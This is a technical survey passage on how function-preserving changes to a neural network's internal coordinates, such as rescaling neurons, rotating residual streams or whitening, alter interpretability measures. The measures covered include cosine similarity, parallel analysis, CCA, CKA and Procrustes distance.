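where d_h is the number of coordinates in the head and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Keys have their own gains γ_k. An uneven stretch of W_Q now changes the scores, and a rotation preserves them only if it is compatible with the gains. One can still multiply W_Q or W_K as a whole by a positive constant, which the normalization cancels. The units of the normalized queries also remain open, because multiplying an entry of γ_q by s and dividing the matching entry of γ_k by s leaves the scores unchanged. With RoPE, both coordinates of a pair need the same s.

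| Activation | Linear maps that leave every output the same | Does the Euclidean cosine survive? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | A positive factor per neuron; reordering | No |
| SwiGLU channels | A nonzero factor per channel; reordering | No |
| Residual stream before RMSNorm | One rotation and one common factor, once the gains are absorbed | Yes |
| Residual stream before LayerNorm | Rotations with R**1** = ±**1**; a common factor; any stretch along **1** | After subtracting each vector's mean |
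| Queries or keys, no position encoding inside the head | Any invertible map, with its inverse transpose on the other side | No |
| Queries or keys with RoPE | A rotation and a positive factor per pair of coordinates | Only within a pair |
| Values | Any invertible map | No |

### How far one function can stretch its similarity matrix

Rescaling is not the only way to alter a hidden layer without altering the outputs. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer,

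f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼᵀx + bⱼ)

where aⱼ holds neuron j's outgoing weights and σ is the nonlinear function. They begin with a catalogue of weight changes that preserve the function for every possible input. Some depend on σ, such as positive factors for ReLU or sign flips for tanh. Others need spare neurons, which may cancel one another or share the work of one neuron.

The paper proves that all these changes act on the hidden activations through three operations on features, and their inverses. A feature is the list v of one neuron's activations over all the inputs. Adding introduces a feature that has no net effect on the output, for instance because its outgoing weights are zero. Duplicating repeats a feature and divides its outgoing weights among the copies. Scaling multiplies a feature by a constant.

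Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, through a similarity matrix that holds the inner product of the activations for every pair of inputs. If the columns of H are the activations, this matrix is a sum with one term per neuron:

HᵀH = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + …

Scaling a neuron by α multiplies its term by α², and adding one exact copy of the neuron doubles the term. In a ReLU network, rescaling can give every term any positive weight without changing the network's function. Networks with other activation functions may not allow rescaling by positive factors, but duplicating neurons can still increase the weight of their terms.

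The paper illustrates this with XOR, the task of detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent from random starting points found six two-neuron ReLU solutions in two families, and the similarity matrices of solutions from different families were almost uncorrelated. The paper then adds to one solution a neuron from the other family, with outgoing weights of zero, and duplicates and enlarges that neuron. The network still computed exactly the same function, but its similarity matrix moved close to that of the other family.

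Theiss and colleagues measure this freedom in general by correlating the off-diagonal entries of the network's matrix with those of a reference matrix, for example one from brain recordings. For ReLU and similar activation functions σ, the range of attainable correlations grows strictly with the number of neurons until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on σ, the inputs and the reference, but not on the function that the network computes. If the reference comes from another network with the same σ and inputs, the upper limit is always 1, because one can add copies of that network's neurons and scale them up.

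When the inputs are affinely independent, correlations arbitrarily close to −1 and 1 are possible for every reference. Affine independence means that no input is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. It requires the number of inputs, P, to be at most one more than the input dimension, which is common with images. A network can reach the full range of correlations once it has P(P − 1)/2 − 1 more neurons than the smallest equivalent network. That is 44 extra neurons for 10 inputs and 4,949 for 100, so the problem is most likely to affect studies with few inputs and a wide layer. In such a study, a high correlation with brain data cannot by itself show that the network and the brain compute similar things.

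### The scale that training selects

In practice, nobody trains a network by copying in useless neurons and enlarging them. Training selects a particular scale, so the scale of a trained network is not entirely arbitrary. Lebeurrier and colleagues note that two rescaled copies of a ReLU network generally follow different paths in training, and that extreme rescaling at the start can make the results arbitrarily poor.

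A model with two weights shows how training can determine the scale of the weights. If the output depends only on the product uv, gradient descent with very small steps conserves u² − v². If u starts at 1 and v at 0.1, the weights are about 2.55 and 2.35 when the product reaches 6, so their ratio has fallen from 10 to 1.09. The final scale still depends on the starting point, but much less than it could, since any ratio gives the same output for a given product. Real networks also seem to stay near balance. In eight public models, Kim found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would equalize the norms of paired projection matrices.

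Theiss and colleagues make the objection precise by asking which of the equivalent settings has the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Weight decay, a common penalty in training, pushes towards such a setting. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias have length p and its outgoing weights have length q, its share of the sum is smallest when rescaling makes the two lengths equal, as with the separate penalties on user and item vectors. Both lengths are then √(pq), and the neuron's share is 2pq. Its activations are √(pq) times what they would be if its incoming weights and bias had length 1, so its term in the similarity matrix has weight pq.

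The product pq also measures how much the neuron contributes to the output. At the minimum, the similarity matrix therefore weights each feature by its contribution to the function, so features that contribute nothing disappear from the matrix, and adding more neurons no longer changes it.

This result requires that the neurons needed for the function can reproduce its linear part without additional neurons. Because ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, neurons with incoming weights w and −w produce the same bend in the function and differ only in the linear part. The similarity matrix is unique if the function also determines how each bend is divided between the w and −w orientations. A sufficient condition for this is that the matrices formed from each bend's outgoing and incoming weights are linearly independent. All six XOR solutions meet these conditions.

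The choice of penalty can also change the similarity matrix selected for the same function. The paper's alternative rule replaces the squared incoming weights in the penalty with the squared activations. For a single feature f, measured before any rescaling, with outgoing weights β, the same calculation then gives a weight of ‖β‖/‖f‖. The original rule gives ‖β‖ when the incoming weights have length 1. The proofs cover only one hidden layer and only the weight changes in the catalogue, which may not include every way to compute a given function. Weight decay also may not bring a network all the way to the minimum.

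The scale may change even after training. Kim points out that compression tools equalize the weights of adjacent layers, move scale from activations into weights, or rotate the residual stream, without changing the network's function before rounding. A cosine similarity measured over hidden neurons in the trained model may therefore differ in the version someone later downloads, even if the two give the same answers.

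### Axes favoured by the optimizer

Training can select axes as well as scales, even where every rotation would preserve the function. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam caused the unusually large coordinates in the residual stream. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested the underlying mechanism inside attention heads. Rotating W_Q and W_K together rotates their gradients in the same way, so ordinary gradient descent keeps the original and rotated heads equivalent. But Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient, which it calculates by squaring gradients entry by entry, and this squaring does not commute with rotation.

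Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47. The two copies in each pair initially computed the same function, differing only by a rotation of their query and key matrices, and saw the same data in the same order. Singh removed biases and query-key normalization to make the symmetry exact. With Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, by four orders of magnitude more than copies that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their products W_QᵀW_K were 56 per cent apart. A rotation would leave this product and the attention scores that depend on it unchanged, so the copies now differed by more than a rotation. With plain gradient descent, the rotated copies stayed as close together as the perturbed ones. The same divergence appeared at the width of GPT-2 small.

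Adam's dependence on axes does not show how much the choice of axes matters in a finished language model. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) measured this for the residual streams of 12 models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another and checked the match on new sentences. They then repeated this after a random rotation, which mixes the axes. If the original axes were arbitrary, the coordinates would match equally well after the rotation.

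The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small difference that favored the original axes in all 12 pairs. Rotation also lowered correlations with individual points in brain scans, from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The original axes also matched linguistic features better, including grammatical correctness and ratings of how pleasant a word is. However, a rotation optimized for the match did far better than the original axes on the model and feature comparisons, so single coordinates are still a poor guide to most of what the stream contains.

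The preference for particular axes grew during training. In Pythia models of five sizes, the average gap between original and rotated axes rose from a nonsignificant 0.003 at the start to 0.014 at the end. De Varda and colleagues name Adam as one possible source of this preference but did not compare optimizers. Singh finds that Muon, a newer optimizer, respects rotations, so language models trained with it would make a useful comparison.

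Rotation doesn't change cosines in the residual stream, so these findings don't undermine them. The findings show that an analysis based only on cosines and distances misses some of the structure that training produced. They also don't settle which units to use, because the correlations used to match coordinates ignore each coordinate's scale.

### Coordinate-free interpretability

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment, wants to allow far more changes of coordinates than any of the classes above. In *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, he argues that researchers don't know which internal structures deserve a meaning, and that their tools should therefore give the same answer in any coordinate system. If g is a reversible, smooth transformation of one layer's activation, the functions before and after it become

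Wentworth's f′ᵢ₋₁ = g ∘ fᵢ₋₁ and f′ᵢ = fᵢ ∘ g⁻¹

and the network as a whole computes what it did before. The transformation g need not be linear. It could, for example, replace the coordinates with a length and a set of angles.

Arbitrary smooth, invertible changes of coordinates preserve few properties of a layer. Near any one input, a layer acts approximately like a matrix, its Jacobian, and suitable coordinates can turn that matrix into any other of the same size and rank. Only the rank stays the same, which shows whether the layer passes its information through fewer variables. Across all inputs, topology is also preserved, such as whether the inputs that produce a given output form a line or a loop, but distances, angles and variances are not.

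Wentworth thinks that allowing every change of coordinates leaves too little structure to study. Some choice of coordinates will always make each layer sparse, so we learn nothing about the network by finding sparsity. He guesses that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs and that topology would add a small amount. He therefore looks for a principled way to restrict the transformations. The restriction might come from the data, such as which pixels are neighbours in an image, or from the training process. He thinks the most promising option is to exclude coordinates that would change drastically after a small change in the weights.

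One commenter replied that researchers have a reason to prefer certain axes, since functions such as ReLU act on single neurons. Wentworth answered that this no longer singles out a coordinate system once nonlinear transformations are allowed. Another commenter proposed using the matrix of inner products between coordinates, whose eigenvectors give a natural set of axes. Wentworth replied that this works only if the permitted changes are rotations. The commenter then suggested also stretching every axis to the same size, which is close to whitening, but conceded that this might not make sense for nonlinear changes.

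A commenter later proposed allowing only transformations that leave a neural network of the usual kind, at least approximately. This excludes polar coordinates and brings back the question of which weight settings compute the same function. For ReLU networks, the commenter cited results that the function determines the weights up to reorderings and rescalings, except on a set of measure zero. Wentworth welcomed the connection.

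This restriction seems to suit trained networks better than complete coordinate freedom, because it keeps the properties that the architecture fixes. But the exceptions, which are networks that a smaller one could replace exactly, may be less rare than "measure zero" implies. The commenter noted that trained networks are often easy to prune, which suggests that many are close to being exceptions. In the exceptions, the spare neurons provide the additional freedom that Theiss and colleagues describe.

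## Experiments that change a network's coordinates but not its outputs

A researcher can test whether an analysis depends on a network's internal coordinates by changing them with a function-preserving transformation, checking that the outputs stay the same, and repeating the analysis. Any difference in the result must come from the coordinates. Cain tested nearest neighbours this way, Karasan tested the number of principal components, and Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, tested measures that compare whole layers.

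### An invertible map before the classifier

Cain trained a two-layer network on Digits, a set of small images of handwritten numerals, and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In both networks, a linear classifier W turns the last hidden activation h into one score per class. Cain replaced h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, which leaves the scores unchanged in exact arithmetic. Every prediction stayed the same, and the scores changed only by rounding errors of about 0.00001.

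Changing the coordinates moved the cosine similarity between the activations of two inputs by 0.133 on average for Digits and by 0.050 for CIFAR-10. Cain also listed the ten nearest neighbours of each input before and after the change, and divided the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one. This overlap averaged 0.72 for both networks. Two lists of ten with m members in common have an overlap of m/(20 − m), so an overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the 10 neighbours stayed and 16 per cent changed. Cain incorrectly takes the Digits figure to mean that roughly 28 per cent changed.

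Cain then varied how unevenly D stretches the CIFAR-10 activations. The condition number κ is the largest stretch divided by the smallest, so a rotation has κ = 1. The cosines stayed the same at κ = 1, but at κ = 20 they changed by 0.08 on average, and about 37 per cent of the images had a new nearest neighbour. A condition number of 20 is not extreme in data analysis. For example, a map that whitens the Digits activations has a condition number of about 49, because their variances along the principal components range from 0.015 to 36.6.

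Most layers permit only some invertible linear maps, so Cain's conclusion from the algebra, that hidden activations are defined only up to an invertible linear map, is too strong. A ReLU layer can absorb only positive scaling factors and reorderings, so a general D has to stay in the network as an extra linear step between the ReLU and the classifier. The new network computes the same function, but it is not another setting of the old network's weights. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm model, every permitted map has κ = 1, so the effect disappears.

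Cain's main point still holds for ReLU layers, since unequal positive factors are enough to change cosines and neighbours. The numbers do not apply to them, because the experiment used a general D, which also mixes neurons. Measuring how many neighbours can change in a ReLU layer would require repeating the experiment with a positive diagonal D. The numbers are more relevant to analysts who transform activations before computing cosines, and to the few places in a network that permit any invertible map, such as the values in an attention head.

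### Rotations and the number of components

A rotation of the residual stream preserves cosines, distances and the variances along the principal components. An analysis can still depend on the axes if one of its steps treats the coordinates one at a time. Karasan found such a step in parallel analysis, a common way to decide how many principal components to keep. The version in the study uses a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate:

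1. Center the columns and compute the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix.
2. Shuffle each column separately and compute the eigenvalues again. Repeat this 50 times.
3. Keep the first component if λ₁ is above the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalues from the shuffled tables. Then test the second component against the second-largest eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

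Shuffling breaks the relations between coordinates, so the eigenvalues of the shuffled tables provide a threshold for how large eigenvalues can become by chance. But each column keeps its own values, and therefore its variance. On average, the covariance matrix of a shuffled table is the original matrix C with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. A rotation Q changes C to QCQᵀ, which has the same eigenvalues but generally a different diagonal, so the rotation can change the threshold without changing the eigenvalues being tested.

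In an example from Karasan's proofs, the activations vary along a single line, with variance λ. If this line is the first coordinate axis, only one column varies. Shuffling that column doesn't change its variance, so the threshold equals λ and parallel analysis keeps no component. If the activations are rotated so that the line points along (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), the variance is split between three columns, as 4λ/9, 4λ/9 and λ/9. Shuffling these columns separately destroys their correlation, and with at least 40 tokens the threshold falls below λ, so parallel analysis keeps one component. This rotation preserves the all-ones vector, so it is allowed even in a LayerNorm model.

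Karasan measured the effect in a system that checks whether a retrieved text contains the evidence for an answer. The system runs parallel analysis on the activations of the text's tokens, then calculates how much of the answer's activations lies in the space spanned by the components it keeps. If this score passes a threshold, the system classifies the text as containing the evidence. The test used five open models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, and questions about company filings, scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. Each question came with two texts, only one of which contained the evidence. Karasan applied five permitted rotations to each model and confirmed on test prompts that the models still produced the same tokens.

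This design gives 75 combinations of model, question set and rotation, each with 100 texts. In the median combination, the number of components changed for 79 per cent of the texts and the decision for 26 per cent. The median change in the number of components was only 2, from an original number usually around 39. The decisions may have changed more than this small difference suggests because Karasan set the thresholds in the original coordinates and kept them after the rotation, so a general shift in the scores could push many texts across a threshold. Comparing the two texts for the same question does not depend on a threshold, and their order reversed in only 10 per cent of cases.

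Parallel analysis shuffles the data at random, so the shuffling could have caused part of the change after rotation. To check this, Karasan reran the analysis on the unrotated activations of four models with a new random seed. The number of components changed for a median of 6 per cent of the texts, compared with 76 per cent after rotation in the same models. None of the 1,200 decisions changed, whereas rotation changed a median of 29 per cent.

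The full system standardizes each coordinate, dividing it by its standard deviation, before parallel analysis, and this step also depends on the axes. To isolate the effect of the moving threshold, Karasan skipped this step and only centered the data. The eigenvalues then stayed the same to within rounding error, but the number of components still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. Standardizing gives every column a variance of 1 in any coordinate system, so the diagonal no longer changes. However, the eigenvalues now do, because standardizing rotated data gives a different table from rotating standardized data. Standardization reduced the share of changed texts by a median of 24 percentage points, but most of the problem remained.

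### Why a better shuffle would not help

Karasan proves that no cleverer way of scrambling the activations can remove the dependence on axes. Suppose a procedure builds random reference data Z using only the table X. An analyst might want three things from it:

- each column of Z contains the same values as the matching column of X, in some order;
- rotating X rotates Z in the same way;
- Z does not have the correlations of X.

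No procedure can provide all three. A rotation can turn any direction in activation space into the first axis. By the first property, the rotated X and Z have the same values along that axis. By the second, the original X and Z must then have the same values along the original direction. Since this holds for every direction, and the values of a set of points along all directions determine the set, Z must consist of the rows of X in a different order. Reordering the rows leaves every correlation intact.

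The proof needs every rotation to be allowed, so it covers RMSNorm models but not LayerNorm models. It also shows that an analyst could give up keeping the original values in each column and use random Gaussian data instead. If these data have the same total variance as X, spread equally over all directions, they rotate correctly and lack the correlations of X.

Another option is to avoid reference data. Karasan tested two scores that depend only on inner products between tokens. One uses the fewest components that together account for 90 per cent of the variance. The other uses all components and multiplies each one's contribution by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the component's eigenvalue and ρ is a tenth of the average eigenvalue. Rotating the models changed these scores by less than 0.0000001.

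| Score | Median AUROC over 15 combinations of model and question set |
|---|---|
| Parallel analysis | 0.703 |
| Components for 90% of the variance | 0.697 |
| All components, weighted | 0.712 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.689 |

The two rotation-invariant scores distinguished the texts about as well as parallel analysis did. This makes sense, because the inner products determine the positions of all the tokens up to a rotation. The scores lose only the tokens' orientation relative to the axes, and the task depends on the answer's position relative to the text. The cutoff also seems to matter little, since the score without one had the highest median. But all the scores are weak, and none is consistently better than the log-probability the model assigns to the answer. A task that activations predicted more accurately might have shown that ignoring orientation reduces accuracy. De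 Varda and colleagues found that the axes of the residual stream carry a little information, so rotation-invariant scores may sometimes miss something useful.

### CCA and CKA

Researchers often ask whether two networks, or two layers of one network, represent a set of inputs in similar ways. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations for the same n inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and with each column centered to have mean zero. The tables can have different numbers of columns, and column 5 of X need not correspond to column 5 of Y.

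Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds two readout vectors, a for one network and b for the other, that maximize the correlation ρ₁ between the scores Xa and Yb. It then finds the pair with the highest correlation, ρ₂, among those whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. The usual summary is the mean of these correlations or of their squares. An invertible linear map of either network's activations doesn't change the set of scores that readout vectors can produce, so it doesn't change these correlations.

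Two variants are designed to make CCA less sensitive to noise in minor directions. SVCCA first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance. PWCCA averages the correlations, giving more weight to scores that account for more of the original activations.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, compares similarity matrices instead. With a linear kernel it is

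CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number is the cosine between the matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each read as one long vector. These matrices contain the inner products between all pairs of inputs, so rotations leave CKA unchanged, and the division removes any common factor. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA and the mean squared CCA correlation both compare every principal component of X with every principal component of Y. CCA counts all of these comparisons equally, whereas CKA weights each one by the variances of the two components.

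The table combines the invariance classes that Kornblith and colleagues and Armenta give for common measures.

| Measure | What it computes | Same after one common factor? | Same after rotation? | Same after a separate factor per neuron? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Mean correlation of the best-matched scores | Yes | Yes | Yes, and after any invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | CCA on the largest principal components | Yes | Yes | Only if the same components remain |
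| PWCCA | Weighted mean of the CCA correlations | Yes | No | No, though exact linear copies always score 1 |
| Linear regression | Share of the variance of X that Y predicts | Yes | Yes | For Y only |
| Linear CKA | Cosine between the similarity matrices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | Rank correlation between the distances in X and in Y | Yes | Yes | No |
| Procrustes distance | Distance that remains after the best rotation | Only if one normalizes first | Yes | No |
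| Soft matching | Distance that remains after the best pairing of neurons | No | No | No |

Kornblith and colleagues list PWCCA as not invariant to invertible linear maps, while Armenta says it cancels them. Both are right, but about different comparisons. If Y is an exact linear copy of X, every canonical correlation is 1, so their weighted mean is 1 for any weights. If X and Y come from two different networks, the correlations differ from one another, so the mean depends on the weights. Because the weights depend on the coordinates of X, rescaling X can then change the result.

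### Rescaled copies of image networks

Armenta made 50 rescaled copies of each of three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). In each copy, every hidden neuron was multiplied by its own random factor between 0 and 2, and the next layer's weights were adjusted to cancel it. A ReLU network can compensate for this change exactly, which is not true of Cain's map. Armenta then compared the last hidden layer of each copy with that of the original on 25,000 images. A similarity measure unaffected by this rescaling would show perfect agreement.

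Armenta ran nine measures, and the six distinct measures of the hidden layer that returned usable values all showed a difference. CKA was between 0.90 and 0.94 for the three networks, RSA was between 0.84 and 0.96, and the Procrustes distance was 23 to 30 per cent of its maximum. Armenta writes that eight measures failed to recover the exact invariance, but that count includes the arccosine of CKA, which duplicates CKA, and a comparison of the outputs, which correctly showed a difference of 0.001 or less. The ninth measure returned no usable value.

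A CKA of 0.9 is still high. Armenta found 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures and 0.01 to 0.06 between a trained network and an untrained one, so CKA placed the rescaled copies well above every other pair. The exact value depends on the factors. If D holds the factors τ₁, τ₂, … and C is the covariance of the original neurons, the formula for a network and its rescaled copy becomes

CKA(X, XD) = Σᵢⱼ τᵢ²Cᵢⱼ² / (√(Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ²) √(Σᵢⱼ τᵢ²τⱼ²Cᵢⱼ²))

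With many uncorrelated neurons, none of which dominates, random factors between 0 and 2 would give a CKA of about 0.75. Correlations between neurons raise this value, because the effects of independent factors partly average out over pairs of different neurons. But other permitted factors can push CKA much lower. With 1,024 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, scaling up one neuron's activations enough brings CKA close to 1/√1024, or 0.03. That is no higher than Armenta's figures for untrained networks, even though the original and rescaled networks compute the same function.

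Networks trained in practice probably differ less, since the public models Kim examined were already close to balance. Armenta acknowledges that the measured differences would shrink towards zero if all the factors were close to 1.

Ordinary CCA would have given exactly 1 for every copy. Armenta left it out of the main comparison but confirmed this on synthetic activations, where PWCCA also gave 1 and SVCCA gave 0.97 to 0.99. SVCCA gives less than 1 because rescaling changes which components account for 99 per cent of the variance. A simpler remedy, which Armenta did not test, is to divide each neuron's activations by their standard deviation. This cancels any positive scaling factor, so all six measures would then show perfect agreement for the copies.

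Armenta proposes comparing networks through a matrix that depends only on the function a network computes. Near almost any input x, a ReLU network acts like an affine map Jx + c. The matrix has one row per class. Each row lists the entries of J for that class multiplied by the matching entries of x, followed by the class's entry of c, so the row adds up to the class's score. Rescaling or reordering neurons without changing the function therefore leaves the matrix unchanged. But when Armenta used the matrix to detect deliberately manipulated images, ordinary hidden activations worked better with five of six detectors.

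### The case against ignoring every linear map

CCA passes Armenta's test, but Kornblith and colleagues had argued in 2019 that measures with this much invariance ignore too much. Their main theorem concerns layers with at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Let X and Y be n × p tables of rank n, so that p ≥ n, and let s be a similarity measure that does not change when an invertible matrix multiplies its first argument. Then, for any third table Z,

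s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z)

The proof constructs an invertible matrix A that turns X into Y. Adding p − n suitable rows to X makes an invertible square matrix X′, and Y can be extended to Y′ in the same way. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible and satisfies X′A = Y′. For the original rows, this means XA = Y, so s gives X and Y the same score. Geometrically, a linear map can send any n linearly independent points to any other n linearly independent points. With 1,000 images and 2,000 neurons, any two layers of full rank therefore get the same score, even if one has random weights and the other has learned to recognize animals.

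The theorem doesn't affect Armenta's comparison, which used 25,000 images and at most 2,048 neurons. It matters most for convolutional networks, some of which have layers with more neurons than the training set has images. CKA is still defined in such cases, but *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that it can show spurious similarity when there are many neurons per input. Armenta used a corrected version of CKA, which gave almost exactly 0 after the images in one table were shuffled.

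The second objection from Kornblith and colleagues is that the scale of a direction carries information, and more data would not resolve it. CCA gives two networks the same score whether they agree only in their largest principal components or only in their smallest. To test whether this matters, they trained ten copies of a small convolutional network from different random starting points. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth.

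| Measure | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

The gap was much smaller for transformers, so the failure of CCA on the convolutional networks is not a general rule. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models and compared the twelve sublayers of their encoders, and every measure worked reasonably well. For activations after the attention or feed-forward step, the mean squared CCA correlation matched 95 per cent of the sublayers correctly and linear CKA matched 86 per cent.

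The transformer results also include a direct test of rescaling, at the learned gains that follow each normalization. CCA is unaffected by the gains, which only rescale the features, and it matched 88 per cent of the sublayers both before and after them. Linear CKA matched 79 per cent before the gains and 96 per cent after them. The function does not determine the scale at this point, yet training produced gains similar enough across the ten models to help identify the sublayers.

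This finding supports Kornblith and colleagues on what training tends to produce, but it doesn't justify reading a low CKA as a difference in function. A measure that ignores both rotations and separate rescaling of each neuron can't also depend on scale. ReLU layers don't require a compromise between these properties, because rotations aren't among their symmetries. A measure that pairs neurons by their correlations would match those symmetries exactly. Kornblith and colleagues mention earlier work of this kind but didn't test it.

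### Testing measures against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, proposed to settle such disputes by experiment. A good measure should be sensitive, giving a large distance when a change affects what a network can do, and specific, giving a small distance when it does not. Armenta's rescaled copies are a test of specificity in which the correct distance is known to be zero.

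Ding and colleagues first compared language models of the BERT family that differed only in their random starting points. PWCCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two such models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. If models with different starting points learn much the same thing, this is a failure of specificity. CKA and the Procrustes distance did better.

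The sensitivity test gave the opposite ranking. Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from the last layer, smallest first, until its distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between the last layers of two networks trained from different random starting points. CKA crossed this threshold only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components. By then, the accuracy of a linear probe that classified film reviews as positive or negative had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The Procrustes distance crossed the threshold with about 85 per cent of the components deleted and the probe's accuracy at 70 per cent. PWCCA crossed it with about 55 per cent deleted and an accuracy of 75 per cent.

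Suppose two layers have the same principal components but different amounts of variance along them. The CCA distance between the layers is zero, because CCA ignores scale. CKA depends mainly on the largest components, because it multiplies the two layers' variances along each component. The squared Procrustes distance sums the squared differences between the layers' singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, so medium-sized components still count.

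Ding and colleagues then built larger tests. In each, they took the best-performing network or layer as a reference and calculated the rank correlation between the others' distances from the reference and their differences from it in performance.

| What varies | Performance on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and layer | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Starting point and deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
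| Starting point of fine-tuning | Misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Starting points of pretraining and fine-tuning | Antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Starting points of pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Procrustes distance always performed close to the best measure, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as a basis for new measures. No measure did well in the last two rows. The third row also shows that initialization can affect how a model handles unusual inputs, so some of the distance that PWCCA found between differently initialized models in the first test may have been real.

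Later benchmarks are broader, but no single measure has proved best overall. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) describes one called ReSi, which contains 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. For each combination, the benchmark compares the 45 pairs formed by ten networks with different random seeds, and checks whether the similarity of their activations tracks differences in their accuracy or outputs. The paper compares its own measures with 24 others, and performance depends heavily on the task. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) instead tests whether a measure can distinguish models with different architectures or training methods, and whether it can distinguish brain regions while matching the same region in different people. Because measures often conflict, the paper combines several of them.

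Tests like those in ReSi compare networks in the coordinates that training produced. If training tends to produce similar scales, a measure that depends on scale can do well in these tests and still show a large difference between two networks that compute the same function. Adding rescaled copies like Armenta's to a benchmark would expose this weakness without requiring anyone to train another network.

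## Whitening and standardization: what they fix and what they distort

An analyst can replace a partly arbitrary activation scale with one taken from data. Standardization gives every coordinate the same variance. Whitening also removes the correlations between coordinates, so that every direction has the same variance. Researchers apply these steps before computing cosines, fitting probes or deleting a concept from a model's activations. The choice between them can reverse the sign of a result.

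### The algorithms

Let h₁, …, hₙ be activations with mean m and covariance C. To standardize them, subtract m from each activation and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. PCA whitening takes four steps:

1. Subtract m from every activation.
2. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the covariance, C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the principal components and the diagonal of Λ holds their variances λₖ.
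3. Rotate the data onto the components by computing Uᵀ(h − m).
4. Divide component k by √λₖ.

ZCA whitening adds a fifth step, which rotates the result back by multiplying it by U. As matrices, the two methods are

W_PCA = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and W_ZCA = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ = C^(−1/2)

Infinitely many matrices whiten the same data. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015) explain in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* that a matrix W whitens data with covariance matrix C whenever WᵀW = C⁻¹, and that rotating whitened data leaves it white. They prove that ZCA keeps the whitened activations as close as possible to the originals in mean squared distance, so coordinate 407 still resembles the old coordinate 407. After PCA whitening, by contrast, the first coordinate is the first principal component. But closeness to the originals depends on their units, so rescaling the data before ZCA rotates the result. Kessy and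 colleagues also describe a version that avoids this dependence by standardizing the data first and then applying ZCA to the correlation matrix.

*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) also lists a variant that adds mmᵀ to the covariance. Cain uses this uncentered matrix too. It can give very different results from the covariance when the mean m is far from zero.

### Whitened cosines and Mahalanobis distance

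Like any linear map, whitening amounts to a change of metric, here to G = WᵀW = C⁻¹. The free rotation has dropped out, so PCA whitening, ZCA whitening and every other exact whitening give the same cosine:

cos_white(u, v) = uᵀC⁻¹v / (√(uᵀC⁻¹u) √(vᵀC⁻¹v))

This number does not depend on coordinates at all. Under an invertible linear map A, the directions become Au and Av and the covariance becomes ACAᵀ, whose inverse is A⁻ᵀC⁻¹A⁻¹. The new inner product is therefore

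(Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀC⁻¹A⁻¹Av = uᵀC⁻¹v

and the same cancellation occurs in the two lengths. Since every permitted change in the earlier table of network layers is an invertible linear map, none of them can alter a whitened cosine, provided that C has an inverse.

The distance that belongs to this metric is the Mahalanobis distance,

√((u − v)ᵀC⁻¹(u − v))

With a single coordinate, the Mahalanobis distance is the difference between two values divided by the standard deviation. With several coordinates, it also accounts for correlations, so a difference that runs against the usual pattern in the data counts for more.

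The invariant cosine for two readout vectors, which uses C instead of C⁻¹, equals the whitened cosine between their corresponding directions. For readout vectors w₁ and w₂, these directions are Cw₁ and Cw₂, and their whitened inner product is (Cw₁)ᵀC⁻¹(Cw₂) = w₁ᵀCw₂. Their whitened cosine is therefore the correlation between the scores that w₁ and w₂ produce.

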